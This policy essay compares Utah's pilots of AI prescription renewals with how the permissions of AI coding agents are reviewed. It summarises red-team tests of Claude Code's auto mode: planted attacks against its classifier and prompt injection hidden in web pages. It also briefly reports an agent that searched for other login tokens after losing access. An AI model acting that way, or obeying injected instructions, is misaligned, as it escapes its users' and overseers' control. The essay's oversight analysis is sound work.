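The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that refills are less routine than they look, because each time a clinician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether the patient has developed side effects or started taking something that interacts with it. Patients who keep refilling a drug without this assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that an illness is getting worse. It objected to any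 plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect said, "no, you don't have a say in it". The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal beforehand, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

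The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The system also had to make the kind of assessment the board described and could not change anyone's treatment. The office would let the pilot advance only if it proved safe and could cancel it at any time.

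The department replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The legislature had told the office to run such tests, and the board's role was advisory. The department denied having any financial interest in the result. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, but invited its members to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

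The state had the better argument on whether to suspend the pilot immediately, since patients were getting at least as much physician review as the board wanted. But that argument applies only to the first phase, and the pilot is meant to test whether the system can do without prior review. The state's reply also doesn't explain why it left the licensing board out until after launch, when consulting it earlier would have been easy.

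The board compared the system with careful practice, which patients don't always get. The Finnish physicians who described renewals as a technical task had too little time for the reassessment that the board's letter described. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said that in American clinics, too, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. It added that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. However, the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic mainly treats.

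The office considered requiring the system to obtain each patient's full health record or arrange a free video appointment. It decided against this because many people have no regular doctor, including about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a video appointment, and note why any patient declined.

The medical board did not get the suspension it wanted, but criticism from its members and from the pharmacy board helped tighten the pilot. The office has removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug. Its memo also proposed extra questions, laboratory tests and physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners. This seems inconsistent with the memo's claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. The office also wanted Doctronic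 to delete a clause in its terms of service that said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The medical board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

### Pressure to widen

Doctronic hopes to expand the system's authority in two ways. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company wants to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. The other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because physicians had judged many of its referrals overly cautious.

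If the system could avoid every unnecessary referral, it would approve about 81% of requests instead of 72%. But a less cautious system would probably also approve some of the 19% of requests that it now rightly refers. The state seems aware of this risk. Its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and adds that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

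The state has been quicker to approve other companies. In mid-March 2026 it signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews a limited set of psychiatric drugs, as TechRepublic reported in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That autumn, the state allowed Nolla Health's system to issue first prescriptions for acne in a three-stage pilot, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

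| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Issue and renew acne treatments for the skin |
| Physicians check everything beforehand | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians check everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
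| Later checks | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's system more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both miss the first-phase mark, although the two companies may not measure physician agreement in the same way.

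Nolla's pilot is a bigger step than the two renewal pilots because its system has to diagnose the patient, yet it requires fewer supervised cases than either. The risk is fairly low, since the system treats only milder acne in adults and chooses from pre-approved treatments. But Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase at last report, about seven months into the company's partnership with the state. When Utah approved Nolla's plan to prescribe without prior review, it therefore probably had little or no evidence of how an AI system performs under those conditions.

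The state approved two more pilots at about the same time, one for refills by August AI and another for pelvic floor exercise plans by Expect Fitness. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. Utah has also strengthened its checks. Outside evaluators will assess new proposals, and the state has signed contracts with organizations including two large health systems to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

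Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, continuing would require a new decision, and it isn't clear whether the office has made one. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona, which, like Texas, has a programme for exempting AI companies from state rules. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, which could give an AI system a more lasting right to practise than an exemption the state can cancel at any time.

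## Who reviews the permissions of AI agents, and what could be borrowed from the professions?

Utah's AI office can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, but no public agency had to approve auto mode before it became Claude Code's default. Anthropic made that decision itself, after paying for tests and working with outside researchers. Other reviews cover particular customers or products. Organisations check what their own agents can reach, and the European Union regulates AI systems it considers high-risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a guide to agents' identity and authorisation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software in advance, and California issues permits for driverless cars.

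| Review | Who starts it | Evidence | Does the finding bind? | Can authority be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of auto mode | The company that makes the agent | Planted attacks | No, the company decides | Yes, by the company, an administrator or the user |
| Access review | The organisation using the agent | Lists of permissions and logs | Yes, inside the organisation | Yes, at once |
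| EU rule on human oversight | The system's provider, before sale | A design that lets people oversee the system | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, regulators can order a system off the market |
| NIST project | NIST | Public comments and laboratory demonstrations | No | It grants none |
| FDA change plan | The device's manufacturer | Planned changes and how to test them | Yes | Yes, under the FDA's general powers over devices |
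| California driverless permits | The car company | Evidence that the cars drive safely | Yes | Yes, wholly or in part |

### What outsiders tested before auto mode became the default

Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, spent two weeks inserting made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode's classifier would catch them. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with advice on how to stop them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic.

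The unseen attacks make the improvement more convincing, because the company couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. But the 7% doesn't measure how often auto mode will fail in ordinary work, because Apollo designed its attacks to be more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned the test but had no access to its 72 scenarios. The testers ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

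Zero successful attacks out of 720 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. It is safer to treat the runs as 72 separate tests, in which case the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. The test also shows little about auto mode itself, which had almost nothing left to stop. Even with Claude Code's permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if three models each faced all 720. Auto-review made a much bigger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

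Neither group could have blocked the change. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a sensible standard, but the announcement doesn't specify what result would have made the company keep manual approval. The researchers in California's abortion pilot, by contrast, decided in advance how many extra complications they would accept. The testing of auto mode was still more than a formality, since Apollo's work led to a better classifier.

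### Access reviews and expiring credentials

An organisation can review its agents' authority more closely than the vendor can, because it knows what each agent is for. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose, then reviewing its access regularly and removing permissions it no longer needs. If the agent's job changes significantly, someone should have to approve its access again. Microsoft also advises reviewing permissions together, which could reveal that a sales agent can both read the customer database and send email.

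Between reviews, an agent may keep access it no longer needs. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* therefore recommends credentials that start with a task and expire when it ends. For actions such as deleting live data, the agent would send a request to a person's separate device and get the extra access only after that person approved. Okta concedes that removing all standing access may mean redesigning the systems an agent uses, so organisations may have to do it gradually.

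Both companies sell tools for managing access, and neither shows how much the advice reduces harm. The survey that Zorz reported found that many organisations can't see everything their agents do, so they would also struggle to follow the advice.

### Rules from governments

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, contains a binding rule on human oversight that doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The rule covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would normally include one that screens job applicants but not an ordinary coding assistant. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's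 output. If a system identifies people by remote biometric scanning, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Anthropic's paid testers could refuse any command but approved most of the dangerous ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, so a company might try to comply by appointing reviewers who rarely refuse anything. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

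The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. A law passed that July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act.

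NIST's project is less advanced and won't bind anyone. It began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). The paper covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project aims to produce a practical guide based on laboratory demonstrations with commercially available products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now invites comments on a rolling basis.

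The FDA has the most useful model for authority that grows over time. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a medical device describes future changes to its AI software in the first application, along with how it will test them. The FDA authorises those changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make them without a new marketing application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that this may suit devices designed to evolve. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, was issued in August 2025.

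Idaho's 2017 law similarly let the pharmacy board add drugs within conditions the legislature had set. The FDA's version is stricter because the manufacturer has to specify the changes beforehand. This requirement is also its main limit, since a new AI model may behave differently in ways nobody foresaw.

### How California took back the freeways

In California, a company needs one permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo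 driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the department restricted Waymo's driverless-testing and deployment permits but cancelled neither, so the cars could still use city streets. They can return to freeways only after the company shows they can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't require.

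The department withdrew permission for one setting before anyone was hurt, and left the company to prove it had fixed the problem. This would be harder with coding agents. Bystanders can see a car drive into a construction zone, but when an agent deletes the wrong files, often only the user and perhaps the vendor will know. A public agency would need reports of such incidents before it could issue anything like the freeway order.

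### Licences, certificates and Amodei's plan

If Iowa or Idaho licensed AI medical services, as legislators there have proposed, a licensing board could investigate complaints and suspend a service, as it can with a nurse. Suspending an AI system would affect more patients than suspending a nurse, because every copy would stop at once, and a board might hesitate to cut off thousands of people who rely on it for refills. The board could instead follow California's example and bar the system from one group of drugs.

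Certification would test an agent before it got access to sensitive work. The Box Commons, a trade association that was still forming, asked NIST to pilot certification and involve insurers in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A certificate could also state how independently an agent may act, much as California's permits distinguish driving with a safety driver from driving without one. The certificate would have to cover the harness as well as the model, since both affected how often agents overstepped in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

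The broadest proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for a law on the most advanced AI models (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026) describes them in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model. The government could block a release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, as long as it followed a defined procedure. Outside evaluators would work in each company with roughly the same access as employees.

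Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model can help improve later ones, and some control over how fast the whole industry advances. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could go further than the federal law in most areas.

This would be much stronger than the review auto mode received, because the government could refuse. But the plan mainly concerns new models, and auto mode changed what existing models could do without a person's approval. Auto mode would probably have escaped review unless the law also covered large changes to permissions.

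In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written in September about Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses his concern by giving the government power to block models, and Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't a complete solution. Still, a company that helps write the rules can shape them to suit itself, as physicians' associations did in Wisconsin.

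### A public case before a default changes

Washington's pharmacists had to submit a written application, open to public comment, before the state's health department would assess their proposal. An AI company that wants to remove a permission prompt for most of its users could similarly publish which actions would no longer need approval, the evidence that this is safe, and the result that would make it restore the prompt. It could then answer comments before making the change.

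Anthropic already did part of this. It published its test results on 7 August, a week before the first switch. It also kept auto mode optional for longer for Enterprise and cloud customers so that their administrators could review the change. People on the other plans had only that week to review it.

A longer wait would do harm if the new default is safer than the old one, as Anthropic's experiment suggests auto mode is. In this case the harm would have been limited, because anyone could have switched on auto mode from 10 July.

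A company might also split a large change into small ones, each too minor to need a public case. A rule that applied whenever a new default removed the need for a person's approval would be harder to avoid. It would have covered the November change that let add-ons to Claude Code use tools without a permission prompt. Finding people to scrutinise the case is a harder problem. Physicians read the pharmacists' application closely because they had something to lose. An AI company's application might attract only its competitors and a few security researchers.

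### Pilots with independent data

AI companies could run better pilots than California's. A company could give a new default to a random half of its users for a month, keep the old one for the rest, and let an outside group count the serious harm in each half. If such harm occurs in one session in 10,000, the group would need about 235,000 sessions on each side to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. No pharmacy trial could recruit nearly that many patients, but a company with a popular coding agent could probably collect that many sessions quickly. Anthropic's February study included a sample of 500,000 interruptions.

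However, the outside group would have to read people's work, which may contain trade secrets or customers' data. Anthropic sampled flagged sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and those users may not be typical. Evaluators embedded in the company could reduce the problem by doing the count there, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Their data would be more independent than the company's own only if they were free to publish results it disliked.

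Switching everyone to a new setting at once exposes users to uncertain effects, just as an experiment does, and without a comparison group it is much harder to learn whether the setting did harm. Users may still object that they never agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Supervised periods that restart with a new model

Saved allow rules carry over to each new model, so a new period of supervision would let users check whether the model should keep them. Evidence about these systems goes out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and by the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review that could have produced different results.

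If Claude Code brought back permission prompts for the first 100 actions after each new model, the prompts would annoy people and probably find nothing. If the model attempts a dangerous command once in every 1,000 actions, there is about a 10% chance that the first 100 will include one. A user who refuses dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, would therefore discover the problem during those 100 actions in just over 1% of cases.

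It would be better to run the same difficult tests on each new model and bring back closer supervision only if it did worse. The company could say in advance which updates count as routine and what they must pass, as manufacturers do in the FDA's change plans. An outside group would have to keep some tests secret so the company couldn't train the model to pass them. Even then, some users might stay on an older, less safe model to avoid the extra supervision.

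Anthropic has adopted a kind of restart for its own research. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the 14-day wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that even a 60-day wait would do little to slow AI down, because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. This is a good objection to using the wait to slow AI down. The wait's value as a supervised period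 depends on whether anyone tests the new model during that time and has the power to extend the wait.

### Grants that expire unless renewed

Some professional authority ends unless someone renews it. Pharmacists' agreements in Washington last two years, and New York's law on independent nurse practitioners runs until July 2030. Agents' permissions often have no expiry date. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent an administrator's role to get a pilot working and never reduce its access. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

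Expiry dates would stop old permissions from piling up, but an agent that loses its login overnight may leave a job half finished. It may also look for another way in, like the agent at Anthropic that searched for other login tokens when it couldn't reach a service.

Renewal can become a formality too. New York has moved its expiry date twice, and users who approve nearly every permission prompt would probably approve most renewals. Software could avoid many renewal requests by letting a permission lapse if the agent hasn't used it for, say, 90 days. The user would decide again only if the agent needed it later.

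Users would still need to decide carefully whether to renew permissions in regular use. A renewal request could help by listing what the agent had done with each permission since the last approval. For a rule that allows any Python program, the list might show the user for the first time how much they had approved.
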